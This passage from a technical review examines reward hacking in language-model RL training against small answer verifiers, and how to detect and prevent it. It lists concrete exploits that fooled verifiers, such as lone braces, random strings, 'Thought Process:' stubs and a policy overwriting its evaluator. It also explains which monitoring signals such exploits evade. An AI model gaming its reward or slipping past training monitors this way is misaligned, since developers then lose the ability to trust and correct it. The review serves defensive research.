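
A verifier's accuracy varies from test to test, even on genuine answers. In Huang and colleagues' tests on extracted answers, general-verifier was among the best, with a precision of 0.991 and a recall of 0.965 when used alone on DeepScaleR. In Zhao and colleagues' test on VerifyBench, it scored 67.65%, less than a point above Math-Verify and 16 points below Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a general model of the same size that wasn't trained as a verifier. It scored 50.20% on a harder version of the benchmark.

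A separate benchmark with the same name ranks two verifiers in the opposite order from Huang and colleagues' test. For *VerifyBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) collected about 4,000 university-level and competition questions in math, physics, chemistry and biology, had the reasoning model QwQ-32B answer them, and asked human experts to label the responses. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, which a policy had exploited on three datasets, scored 81.91%. General-verifier, which had clearly beaten it in the Huang test, scored 79.01%.

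Differences in input probably explain much of this variation. Huang and colleagues tested verifiers on short extracted answers. The scores of 81.91% and 79.01% come from whole responses, which averaged more than 4,500 tokens, and every verifier in that test received xVerify's prompt. When the researchers limited the output to eight tokens, neither of these two verifiers gave a valid verdict, because both write out their reasoning first. A published accuracy therefore applies to a particular combination of model, prompt, input format and output limit, and developers who change any of these for training need to measure it again.

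A single accuracy figure also doesn't show whether a verifier tends to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) built a test called Principia VerifyBench from answers that are hard to compare, such as matrices and piecewise functions. They sampled 200 answers on which Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed. Math-Verify had accepted half of them, and o3 had accepted the other half. Two people judged each answer, and the researchers kept the 168 on which they agreed, 75 correct and 93 wrong. The error counts below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

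| Verifier | Agreement with humans (%) | Wrong answers accepted (of 93) | Correct answers rejected (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| general-verifier (1.5B) | 82.7 | 14 | 5 |
| CompassVerifier-3B | 81.6 | 5 | 26 |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 88.7 | 4 | 15 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 91.7 | 4 | 10 |
| Qwen3-4B, not fine-tuned as a verifier | 92.3 | 8 | 5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, not fine-tuned as a verifier | 95.2 | 2 | 6 |
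| Math-Verify | 6.0 | 88 | 70 |

General-verifier's errors in the table add up to 19, but its agreement rate implies 29. The other ten are probably cases where it returned no usable verdict.

General-verifier and CompassVerifier-3B have almost the same agreement rate but make opposite mistakes. CompassVerifier-3B rejects a third of the correct answers, which would slow a policy's learning. General-verifier accepts almost three times as many wrong answers as CompassVerifier-3B does, and a policy can exploit only these wrong acceptances. Aggarwal and colleagues attribute the lower agreement of fine-tuned verifiers mainly to low recall, which is true of CompassVerifier but not of general-verifier.

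Math-Verify's 6% is a poor guide to its usual accuracy because the test contains only cases where it disagreed with o3, so it is wrong whenever o3 is right. Qwen3-4B's lead over the smaller fine-tuned verifiers is more informative, but it was measured on genuine answers from strong models. The 168 cases are harder than those in most tests but, like those, were not designed to measure how a verifier handles a brace or a blank space.

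Aggarwal and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter policy, with three of these verifiers. When they used problems from DeepScaleR, whose answers are mostly short and numerical, the policies' average benchmark scores finished within two points of each other. When they used their own collection of about 249,000 problems with complex answers, the policy's score rose from 13.3 to 31.8 with GPT-OSS-120B and to 16.3 with Math-Verify, but fell to 9.5 with general-verifier.

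The researchers conclude that even a slightly imperfect verifier can seriously harm training. Yet Math-Verify, which had by far the lowest agreement on their test, produced a better policy than general-verifier did. General-verifier's tendency to accept wrong answers could explain this, but they report neither an oracle reward nor the policy's outputs, so hacking is only one possible explanation. The policy trained with general-verifier fell from 12.5 to 0.4 on AIME 2024 but rose from 18.1 to 31.1 on GPQA-Diamond, so it had not simply stopped answering questions.

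This run may also have gone wrong earlier than the math runs that exploited R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, in which the policies improved by more than 14 points before they collapsed. Aggarwal and colleagues normally save a checkpoint every 50 steps and keep the one with the best validation score. If they did so here, even the best checkpoint was worse than the untrained model, so the damage probably began within the first 410,000 responses, before the divergence in any of the math runs.

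## Which verifiers have held up in training, and what sets them apart?

Policies have trained against xVerify-3B, general-verifier and TinyV without any detected hacking. For xVerify-3B, Huang and colleagues published the training and oracle rewards at seven checkpoints, but they ran the experiment only once. General-verifier has the most runs without detected hacking, but it also failed in two other settings. The only evidence for TinyV is benchmark scores.

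### Runs without detected hacking

Huang and colleagues used xVerify-3B and general-verifier, like R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, to recheck answers that Math-Verify had rejected. The policy was again the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. The last column gives scores from the hacked runs with R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B.

| Model in the hybrid | Training problems | Test | Score | Math-Verify alone | R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B |
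|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-3B | DeepScaleR | AIME 2024 | 21.7 | 15.3 | 17.8 |
| general-verifier | DeepScaleR | six math benchmarks | 57.0 | 55.0 | 55.6 |
| general-verifier | Skywork-OR1 | six math benchmarks | 60.6 | 58.7 | 55.5 |
| general-verifier | WebInstruct-Verified | GPQA-Diamond | 45.0 | 41.4 | 35.9 |

For the xVerify-3B run, the researchers reported these values:

| Step | 50 | 250 | 300 | 350 | 400 | 450 | 550 |
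|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 0.433 | 0.508 | 0.523 | 0.534 | 0.555 | 0.524 | 0.556 |
| Oracle reward | 0.432 | 0.505 | 0.520 | 0.530 | 0.552 | 0.523 | 0.553 |
| AIME 2024 (%) | 6.9 | 15.2 | 18.6 | 17.2 | 16.2 | 19.3 | 21.7 |

The two rewards never differ by more than 0.004, and the gap does not grow. A small gap can hide wrong acceptances, because wrong rejections offset them. In the static test on DeepScaleR, this hybrid rejected 2.3% of correct answers. If it rejected the same share during training, about 1.3% of all responses at step 550 were correct but rejected, and about 1.6% were wrong but accepted. In the hacked run on WebInstruct-Verified, at least 20% of responses were wrong but accepted.

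Huang and colleagues write that accuracy on AIME 2024 rose steadily, but it fell from 18.6% to 16.2% between steps 300 and 400. With swings of that size, the final 21.7% isn't enough to establish that xVerify-3B trains better policies than the untuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, whose best checkpoint scored 20.4%. Still, the policy had not collapsed by step 550.

The general-verifier run on Skywork-OR1 lasted 700 steps, 300 more than the policy took to exploit R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B on the same problems. Compared with Math-Verify alone, general-verifier raised the score on AMC 2023 from 66.1 to 72.7 and on OlympiadBench from 48.9 to 52.9, but lowered it on Minerva Math from 38.6 to 35.3. The gain on GPQA-Diamond was seven questions out of 198, which could be chance. General-verifier also had an advantage on WebInstruct-Verified, because Ma and colleagues had trained it on answers to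 questions they collected for that dataset.

Other groups have had mixed results with general-verifier. Aggarwal and colleagues tested two policies that Ma and colleagues had trained with it on WebInstruct-Verified. The 4-billion-parameter policy averaged 26.9 across math and science benchmarks, up from 13.3 for its starting model, and the 7-billion-parameter one averaged 20.8, up from 13.8. In their own run on DeepScaleR, limited to 1,000 steps of 8,192 responses, training with general-verifier raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 13.3 to 29.9, compared with 28.7 for Math-Verify.

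The same starting model got worse when researchers trained it with general-verifier on their own problems, which have longer and more complex answers. A small verifier that can't follow a long formula has to judge it by appearance, which may be why general-verifier did well on one dataset and badly on the other. Successful training on short answers is therefore weak evidence that a verifier will work on long ones.

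TinyV's results are encouraging but harder to interpret. Gupta and Joshi list a final score of 54.46 for the policy that Xu and colleagues trained with TinyV, compared with 51.82 for rules alone. But Xu and colleagues don't report TinyV's false-positive rate, and the higher score doesn't rule out hacking, because the best checkpoint of the hacked DeepScaleR run also beat the policy trained with rules.

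### Does skipping the reasoning protect a verifier?

Huang and colleagues recommend discriminative verifiers over generative ones and offer two explanations for why they are more robust. First, a discriminative verifier writes no reasoning for the policy to manipulate. If the answer box contains an AI's assurance that the answer is correct, a generative verifier may repeat the assurance in its reasoning and then accept the answer. Second, a model trained only on verdicts learns to separate correct answers from wrong ones, while a model trained to write explanations may also learn irrelevant stylistic cues.

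Aggarwal and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of reward models trained on human preferences, which they consider prone to hacking because these models do not reason before outputting a single score.

Huang and colleagues tested only two discriminative verifiers, both xVerify models from the same developers and trained on the same data. The models' robustness could therefore come from that data rather than from the form of their verdicts. xVerify was trained on responses from many language models, while R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B was trained on answers from one strong model.

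Zhao and colleagues' results help separate the two. They had four untuned models judge their ten responses that contain no answer. Each model first gave an immediate yes or no, then judged again with written reasoning, where the majority verdict of five attempts counted. The table shows how often each model accepted the responses, averaged over five test sets. The averages for the two Llama models with reasoning are calculated from the published rates for individual responses.

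| Judge | Immediate verdict (%) | Reasoning and majority vote (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8 | 50.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 76.9 | 41.5 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 80.6 | 69.4 |

When giving immediate verdicts, three of the four models accepted most of the empty responses, and those three accepted fewer when they reasoned first. Only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did worse with reasoning, mainly because its acceptance rate on the grade-school problems of GSM8K rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of reasoning, since the runs with reasoning also used voting and slightly more random sampling. Still, the results don't fit the idea that written reasoning is generally what makes a verifier easy to fool.

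Training a verifier to give an immediate verdict seems to matter more than simply prompting it for one. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the Multi-sub RM, which was fine-tuned from it, both see the question and reply yes or no. The average acceptance rate was 12.6% for the original model and 1.1% for the fine-tuned one, though their prompts differ somewhat, which might account for part of the drop.

This fits Huang and colleagues' second explanation, but it doesn't show that a reasoning verifier trained on the same examples would be worse. Fine-tuning has had mixed effects on generative verifiers. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B accepted more fake answers than the model it was fine-tuned from. But General-verifier accepted 7.7% of them, compared with 23.7% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a close relative of General-verifier's base model.

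VerifyRM-1.5B is the clearest counterexample to the recommendation. It gives a score without reasoning, and the policies trained against it collapsed. Several differences between that experiment and the xVerify-3B run could explain the opposite outcomes.

| | xVerify-3B | VerifyRM-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Output | A generated verdict, correct or incorrect | A score between 0 and 1 from an added layer |
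| Input during the run | Extracted answer | Whole response |
| Role | Rechecks Math-Verify's rejections | Sole source of reward |
| Policy | Qwen2.5-7B, base version | Instruction-tuned models of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters |
| Labels in its training data | From GPT-4o and people | Where Math-Verify and Qwen3-4B agreed |
| Outcome | No divergence in 4.5 million responses | Collapse after about 1.0 million |

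xVerify was designed for whole responses, but its run followed the framework of Huang and colleagues' other experiments, in which the model received only the extracted answer. Extraction limits what the policy can show the verifier. It can't stop every exploit, though, because a brace or a random string fits in the answer box.

The hybrid arrangement also gives little direct protection. Math-Verify rejects a brace and then passes it to the model, which judges it as it would have alone. The arrangement helps indirectly, because Math-Verify reliably rewards most correct answers, so an exploit has to compete with honest attempts that earn more. The runs with R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B used both extraction and the hybrid arrangement and still failed.

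Whether the reward is binary or graded may matter more. Suppose all eight responses to a problem are wrong. If xVerify-3B rejects them all, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them. VerifyRM would probably give them slightly different scores, which GRPO turns into large advantages. The policy can therefore move toward an exploit in small steps, each scoring slightly higher than the last, before it produces any output that the verifier fully accepts. Training with VerifyRM's scores rounded to 0 or 1 would test this explanation.

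The policy's small size could also have contributed. A 1.5-billion-parameter model fails more of DeepMath's difficult problems than a larger one would, and an exploit adds the most reward on problems the model would otherwise fail.

The evidence supports a narrower recommendation than Huang and colleagues'. xVerify and the Multi-sub RM, which rejected nearly all of the fake answers in these tests, both give yes-or-no verdicts and were trained on varied responses. Because they share both features, the tests can't show whether the verdict format helps beyond the benefit of the varied training data.

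### Are larger judges safer?

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct has almost 50 times as many parameters as the 1.5-billion-parameter verifiers, but a policy exploited it sooner than other policies exploited R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B and VerifyRM. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 web questions from WebInstructSub using REINFORCE, an older algorithm that also makes rewarded responses more likely. They made one pass through the questions and sampled four responses to each, for a total of about 120,000 responses.

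During the run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the policy moved sharply away from its starting model. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, ten times that used in the VerifyRM runs, did not prevent this. The researchers then gave the trained policy 5,000 other questions. It answered 94.26% of them with "Thought Process:" and 3.00% with "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and most of the other answers were variations on these two phrases. The judge accepted about 90% of the answers.

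The policy probably found this exploit quickly because solutions often begin with such phrases, and it only had to stop writing after one. It would put a lone brace in the answer box by accident much less often.

Zhao and colleagues later tested the whole Qwen2.5 family on their ten responses and found no simple trend with size. The 0.5-billion-parameter model accepted them least often, but it was useless as a judge because it showed almost no agreement with GPT-4o on real answers. Acceptance was high at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, low at 7 and 14 billion, and high again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the smallest model only detects whether two strings differ, the next two pick up a loose similarity without checking it, and the middle sizes can compare answers properly. The largest may do worse because they tend to solve the problem themselves. Model family can matter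 more than size. Llama-3-8B-Instruct accepted empty responses six times as often as the similarly sized Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

Huang and colleagues' result for the 72-billion-parameter model seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues'. Huang and colleagues found that it accepted only 1.2% of fake answers overall and 0.4% of single symbols, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that it accepted a comma on 77.3% of MATH problems. The difference probably comes from the prompt rather than the choice of symbols, since both lists include a comma. Huang and colleagues' prompt for untuned models left out the question, and when Zhao and colleagues took the question out of their own prompt, acceptance of the comma on MATH fell to 1.7%. Zhao and colleagues' original prompt told the model to reject incomplete solutions, but that instruction gave little protection.

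Larger models did somewhat better in Huang and colleagues' test, but their worst results did not always improve.

| Untuned judge | Fake answers accepted, average (%) | Worst type (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.2 | 12.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.2 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.6 | 16.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.2 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 12.0 | 37.8 |

The largest general model's average rate was a fifth of the smallest's, but their worst rates were about the same. The math version of the 72-billion-parameter model did worse than the smallest general model. A developer who chooses a judge by size alone could get one that accepts more than a third of answers that vaguely claim to be correct. The two xVerify models, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, accepted at most 1.1% of any type. The smaller one also accepted 93.5% of correct answers on DeepScaleR, so its robustness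 didn't come from rejecting everything.

Some large judges have nevertheless worked well in training. Aggarwal and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to train four policies on their problems with complex answers. All four gained between 7 and 19 points on the benchmark average. The responses of Qwen3-4B-Base also grew longer over the run. GPT-OSS-120B reasons before it answers, so it is also a generative verifier that supported long training without a visible collapse. It activates only 5.1 billion of its parameters for each token, so it needs less compute than its total size suggests, though all of the parameters still take up memory.

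Plesner and colleagues' comparison supports the same conclusion, since their policy earned a higher reward with a 30-billion-parameter verifier than with a 4-billion-parameter one. According to Gupta and Joshi, the study's other experiments used unit tests for programs as the reward, so the result may not apply to comparing math answers.

A language model judge also did no measurable harm when the task was to explain access-control decisions. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy to explain why an access-control program allows or blocks a request. They could calculate exactly which features of the request determined the decision, so they knew the true reward for every explanation. In one run, a Claude Haiku model identified the features that each explanation cited. The true reward rose from 0.731 to 0.865 in 150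 steps, close to the 0.871 average of two runs with an exact verifier.

This is weak evidence for judges of math answers, because it comes from one short run and because identifying the features a text mentions is a narrower task than deciding whether two formulas are equal. The same study also shows that a policy can exploit a verifier that isn't a language model. When a hand-written formula didn't penalize irrelevant features, the policy learned to cite almost everything, and its true reward fell to 0.667 in one run and 0.639 in another.

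### Weak policies and short runs

A verifier can hold up in training because the policy never finds its weaknesses. Huang and colleagues suggest this happened with the untuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which held up in their training run despite failing many of their probes. The same may be true of general-verifier, which accepted random strings more often than R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B did.

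A rough calculation shows how much luck each clean run may have needed. Suppose the policy leaves a stray brace in the answer box once in 100,000 responses, and training does not change this rate. The numbers below combine that assumption with how often the verifiers accepted single symbols in Huang and colleagues' probes.

| Verifier and dataset | Responses | Expected braces | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
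| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, DeepScaleR (before divergence) | 3.7 million | 37 | 11 |
| general-verifier, Skywork-OR1 | 5.7 million | 57 | 3 |
| xVerify-3B, DeepScaleR | 4.5 million | 45 | 0.1 |

The true frequency of braces is unknown, but it doesn't much affect the ratios between the verifiers. The policy trained with xVerify-3B may never have received a reward for a brace. The policy trained with general-verifier may have received a few without learning to output braces more often, perhaps because they came on problems it could often answer correctly. The results could differ in another run.

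The length of the xVerify-3B run is a more serious limitation. The run continued for only 100 steps past the step at which the policy trained with R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B on the same problems had begun to exploit that verifier. This margin is small, because exploitation can start at different steps in identical runs. The probe results are a better reason to trust xVerify-3B than the length of its run.

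The evidence is mixed on whether a stronger policy exploits a verifier more. Arunkumar and colleagues found one case where ability mattered. They trained two versions of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, which had different amounts of preparatory training, against the formula that ignores irrelevant features. Compared with training on the exact reward, the weaker version lost 0.017 in true reward, which could be chance, while the stronger one lost 0.087. But a stronger start did not increase the damage for Qwen3-4B, so ability may matter only until the policy can carry out the exploit.

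Other exploits require almost no ability. Li and colleagues' 0.5-billion-parameter policy fooled general-verifier by leaving solutions unfinished. Exploits also increase a weak policy's reward more, because it rarely solves problems correctly. A more capable policy can therefore find some exploits more easily but gain less reward from them on problems it can already solve.

There are also too few clean runs to show that failure is rare. General-verifier has six: three by Huang and colleagues, one by Aggarwal and colleagues on DeepScaleR, and the two policies from Ma and colleagues. If all six were independent and equally likely to fail, a failure rate of 39% per run would still produce six clean results about 5% of the time. The true uncertainty is greater, because researchers are unlikely to release a policy that has collapsed. xVerify-3B has only one run, and a verifier that failed in half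 of its runs would produce one clean result half the time.

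## How can exploitation be detected and prevented?

A few training runs without exploitation are only weak evidence that the next run will be free of it, so developers have to monitor every run while it is in progress. The most reliable check is to compare the training reward with an oracle reward from an independent judge at every checkpoint. Prevention is harder, and researchers have tested few of the proposed remedies in training runs that use a small trained verifier.

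### How many answers to check

Let *g* be the size of the gap that the developer wants to catch. To have an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% significance level, the sample needs about

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,\sigma^2}{g^2}$$

answers. Here σ is the standard deviation of a single measurement, and 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². If the judge scores a fresh sample and the developer compares the result with the training reward for the whole batch, σ² is at most 0.25. If the verifier and the judge score the same answers, their verdicts mostly cancel, and σ² is *a* + *b* − *g*², where *a* is the share of answers that are wrong but accepted and *b* the share that are correct but rejected. The second column below assumes that *b* is 0.013, as estimated above for the xVerify-3B run.

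| Gap to detect | Answers needed, fresh sample | Answers needed, same answers scored twice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 49 | 37 |
| 0.02 | 4,900 | about 900 |

A few dozen answers are enough to detect hacking on the scale of the WebInstruct-Verified run. The gaps in the xVerify-3B run are too small and steady to have come from two separate samples, so Huang and colleagues probably scored the same 1,000 answers twice at each checkpoint. If so, their check could have caught a gap of 0.02.

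At the GPT-4o rate that Chen and colleagues paid, 1,000 grades cost about $2, so checking a 700-step run every 50 steps costs only about $30. False alarms are a bigger problem than cost. With 14 checks at the 5% level, a run without exploitation has about an even chance of triggering at least one. Requiring a gap of three standard errors largely prevents false alarms but nearly doubles the sample sizes needed.

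With a hybrid verifier, developers can look for exploits among the responses that only the model accepts. On DeepScaleR, Math-Verify accepts 93.5% of correct answers, and the hybrid with xVerify-3B accepts 97.7%. If half of the policy's responses are correct, the ones that only the model accepts make up about 2% of all responses. An exploit that appears in another 2% would double that count, whereas chance moves it by only about 0.2 percentage points in a batch of 8,192 responses. Developers don't need a judge to count these responses. A rise could also mean that the policy has started writing correct answers in a new notation, but reading ten of the answers that only the model accepted would show which explanation is right.

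*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* also uses a more sensitive measure than the overall gap. Among the criteria that the training verifier newly credits as training proceeds, it measures the share that the reference panel rejects. Gupta and Joshi report that this share grew from 39% to 65% on medical prompts under the weak verifier. For math answers, the equivalent would be to audit only problems on which the policy earns a reward now but earned none at the start, since problems it could always solve would dilute the sample.

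All of this depends on the judge, which should come from a different model family than the verifier and should not have labelled the verifier's training data. For math, leaving the question out of the judge's prompt makes the judge harder to fool.

### Warning signs in the training curves

Some hacked runs also show up in statistics that training software already records, such as the jump in reward in the VerifyRM run, or the shrinking responses and rapid drift from the starting model in Zhao and colleagues' run. A developer can also count how often each exact final answer occurs across different problems and look for one that is becoming more common. Small integers are common answers in any math dataset, so a rise in an answer's frequency matters more than how frequent it is.

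Each of these signs misses some exploits. A policy can write a page of reasoning and then put a brace in the answer box, which leaves the response length almost unchanged. Random strings never repeat, although the one Huang and colleagues published would stand out among final answers because it is nearly 200 characters long. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over possible next tokens, and Gupta and Joshi advise against using it as a sign of health.

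A jump in reward is also a late warning sign. VerifyRM's reward spiked at about the same time as the policy's accuracy collapsed. Developers therefore need frequent checkpoints so that they can go back to one from before the jump and change the verifier.

Moya and colleagues prove a general limit on monitoring. It applies even if a monitor has access to every prompt, response and verdict of a run, together with the policy's weights, probabilities and gradients. Training depends on the verdicts and not on whether the responses are correct, so these data look the same whether all the accepted responses are correct or some are wrong. A monitor that uses nothing else will therefore raise the alarm equally often in both cases, however much of the data it collects.

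The warning signs above get around this limit by using outside knowledge, such as the obvious fact that a brace is not the sum of three fractions. These signs would miss a wrong formula with a plausible length and form, which only someone who can check the mathematics would notice. Moya and colleagues therefore add outside knowledge to the training itself. They audit some of the accepted responses for correctness and use the labels to correct the policy's updates. In their language model experiment, this reversed the fall in accuracy. The correction works only if it is stronger than the pull of the verifier's reward toward the exploit.

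Example sentences can also supply outside knowledge. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, Wu and Tang used contrasting pairs of sentences to find a direction in the policy's internal activations that tracked cheating on programming tasks. They reduced the advantage of responses that scored high on this direction. Phi-4-mini's cheating rate fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and the share of problems it solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. Phi-4-mini cheated by overwriting its evaluator, and nobody has tried the method on a policy that fools an answer verifier.

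### Testing the verifier before training

Testing a verifier on nonsense takes little work. Huang and colleagues used 6,123 fake answers, fewer than the responses in one of their training steps, and every label is known in advance because none of the answers is correct.

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* automates such tests through *fuzzing*, a software engineering technique in which a program generates many altered inputs to find ones that another program mishandles. The method gives each altered answer to the verifier under test and to a stricter version, and records the cases that only the first accepts. On average, a deliberately faulty math checker accepted 83% of the wrong answers. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut this to 23%, and a tighter numerical tolerance cut it to zero. When the fuzzer kept the successful cases and altered them further, the share of cases that only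 the faulty checker accepted rose from 51% to 100% in one round.

In the same test, Math-Verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong cases. All ten mentioned the right value without presenting it as the final answer. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60. Both checkers accepted all 40 correct answers in this test, although a stricter checker can reject correct answers in general, as the paper warns.

These experiments cover only hand-written programs, but adaptive search should transfer well to trained verifiers, because variations on a known exploit can also work against them. For example, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o accepted "mental process", which is similar in meaning to "Thought process:", as the answer to 16.1% of GSM8K questions.

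A verifier that passes a test can still fail in training. If it rejects a pattern on all 471 test problems, its true acceptance rate for that pattern could still be as high as 0.6%, and those acceptances might all be on one type of problem. The policy may also find a pattern that the test didn't include.

A verifier with a lower error rate doesn't guarantee a better policy either. Egashira and colleagues loosened their exact arithmetic checker to also accept sums within a certain distance of the true one, and the policies' accuracy stalled at a mediocre level. They then had the checker accept errors only above the true sum, or only below it. This checker accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, yet the policies ended up worse, probably because it rewarded them for consistently guessing too high or too low.

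### Filtering out malformed answers

A simple program could reject malformed answers before they reach the verifier model. It might require at least one letter or digit, check that brackets are balanced, and limit the answer's length relative to the reference answer. A lone brace would fail the first two checks, and a string of 200 random characters would fail the third, so the filter would stop both main exploits against R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B. It would also stop the blank space that general-verifier often accepts.

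Nobody seems to have tested whether reward penalties prevent exploitation of a small trained verifier. Ma and colleagues penalized missing answers and unusual lengths when they trained with general-verifier, but did not run a comparison without the penalties. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) addresses a related problem in medical multiple-choice questions, where policies gave the answer too early or wrote their reasoning outside the required tags. Its reward targets badly structured responses, not answers that fool a verifier model.

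The filter would miss many other exploits, such as the ordinary word "Solution" or a well-formed sentence in which an AI gives assurance that the answer is correct. If it blocked all the single symbols and random strings in Huang and colleagues' test but nothing else, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B's average acceptance rate would fall only from 18.8% to 15.7%. The policy might still take much longer to find an exploit, because the remaining ones are less likely to appear by accident in a math solution.

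The filter would also reject some correct answers, such as the half-open interval [0, 1), which has unbalanced brackets, or a science answer written as a sentence much longer than the reference. Developers can measure how often this happens before using the filter by running it on answers already labelled correct.

A hybrid verifier cannot replace such a filter, because its rules pass every exploit on to the model. Some projects use the model less often. Agrawal and colleagues, in work that Gupta and Joshi review, consulted a process reward model only when every response to a problem had failed, and this avoided the hacking they saw when it supplied the whole reward. The same restriction could backfire with an answer verifier, because on problems that the policy never solves, there are no correct responses to earn reward alongside an exploit.

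Cai and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi also review, use the small model to estimate how often the rules are wrong, not to decide individual rewards. They have it check about 10% of the answers that the rules reject, then use the resulting estimate to adjust the policy's updates. When the rules wrongly rejected certain formats, this method raised the policy's score from 20.4 to 31.2. A brace that fools the model would distort the estimate but would not itself earn a reward. The method assumes that errors are random within each class of answer, and nobody has tested it against an exploit.

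### Training the verifier to reject empty answers

Zhao and colleagues repaired the verifier itself. They took 20,000 questions from the 160,000 examples behind the Multi-sub RM and had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, which typically announces what the solution will do, and labelled it as incorrect. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on all 180,000 examples and called the resulting models Master-RM. None of the ten responses in their test appears among the new examples.

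| Verifier | Answerless responses accepted, average (%) | Worst case (%) | VerifyBench accuracy (%) | Accuracy on the harder version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before fine-tuning | 12.6 | 31.0 | 89.05 | 80.20 |
| Multi-sub RM (7B) | 1.1 | 11.5 | 95.00 | 82.50 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1 | 2.9 | 94.45 | 84.40 |
| Master-RM-32B | 0.8 | 5.4 | 95.15 | 86.80 |

The extra examples did not make the verifier noticeably worse at judging real answers. They also helped against outputs that look nothing like them: all 20,000 are sentences, yet acceptance of a blank space on NaturalReasoning fell from 11.5% to 0.1%. But most of the improvement over the original model came from the first 160,000 examples, which the Multi-sub RM already had. A verifier that starts out weak, such as general-verifier, would be a stronger test of the method. Its known exploit in training consists of the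 kind of unfinished solution that these examples teach a verifier to reject.

Zhao and colleagues tested Master-RM only on fixed responses, which did not include braces, random strings or fake system messages, and they did not train a policy against it. Gupta and Joshi describe a related experiment during training. Fine-tuning a judge on inputs that had fooled it cut the mean number of false positives from 655 to 42 over ten seeds, but a new search still found other weaknesses.

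Which errors are repaired matters as much as how many. In the multiplication task of Li, Pandey and Chen, two repairs that removed the same number of verifier errors led to true accuracies that differed by up to 38 points. They recommend starting with wrong answers that the model already gives to many different problems. For a small verifier, this suggests sampling the untrained policy, finding the malformed outputs that it repeats, and adding those to the verifier's training data. Their transformer had only 100,000 parameters, so the result may not hold for a 7-billion-parameter policy, but the sampling takes little enough compute to be worth doing anyway.

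### Updating the verifier during the run

Hong and colleagues keep training VerifyRM while the policy learns. Their method, Cooper, does the following at each step.

1. VerifyRM scores the policy's responses, and GRPO updates the policy as usual.
2. For each problem, the program picks at random one response that Math-Verify accepts. This is the positive example.
3. An assistant model rewrites that response so that it ends in a wrong answer. If Math-Verify still accepts the result, the assistant tries again. This is the negative example.
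4. The program updates VerifyRM to widen the difference between the two scores. If a problem has no valid pair, it contributes nothing to this update.

The loss for a pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(R(q,a,o_{\text{pos}}) - R(q,a,o_{\text{neg}})\big)$$

where *R* is VerifyRM's raw score, *q* the question, *a* the reference answer, *o*_pos and *o*_neg the two responses, and σ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.69 when both responses score the same, 0.05 when the correct one leads by 3, and 3.05 when it trails by 3. VerifyRM therefore changes most on pairs that it gets wrong.

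Cooper prevented the collapse. The Qwen policy averaged 58.02% on the five benchmarks, compared with 57.48% for training with the rule-based Math-Verify alone, and the Llama policy averaged 42.69%, up from 42.19%. These leads of about half a point come from single runs and are small enough to be chance. Cooper still reached 57.86% in the Qwen run when VerifyRM's scores were rounded to 0 or 1, so it doesn't depend on graded rewards.

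It is unclear why Cooper works. The negative examples are complete solutions with a wrong ending, so if the policy discovered that outputting a brace earns a high score, VerifyRM would not be trained on that output. If Cooper works mainly because the verifier keeps changing, some exploits could survive the updates. A direct fix would be to have an independent judge look for wrong outputs that VerifyRM accepts, then train VerifyRM on them as negative examples.

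Cooper also depends on a precise rule-based verifier. On VerifyBench, 96% of the answers that Math-Verify accepted were correct, which makes it a good source of positive examples. But its recall was only 63%, and problems whose answers it can't parse produce no pairs, so VerifyRM isn't updated on the problems where a trained verifier is most useful. Low recall also weakens the check on negative examples. If the assistant mistakenly leaves an answer correct, Math-Verify has a 37% chance of rejecting it, in which case VerifyRM learns to give a correct answer a low score.

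Hong and colleagues list this dependence as a limitation of the method, along with the cost of training two models at once and the need for an assistant. In their runs, the assistant was the model the policy started from, and it had to write at least one complete solution for every usable problem.

### Using an oracle for some of the steps

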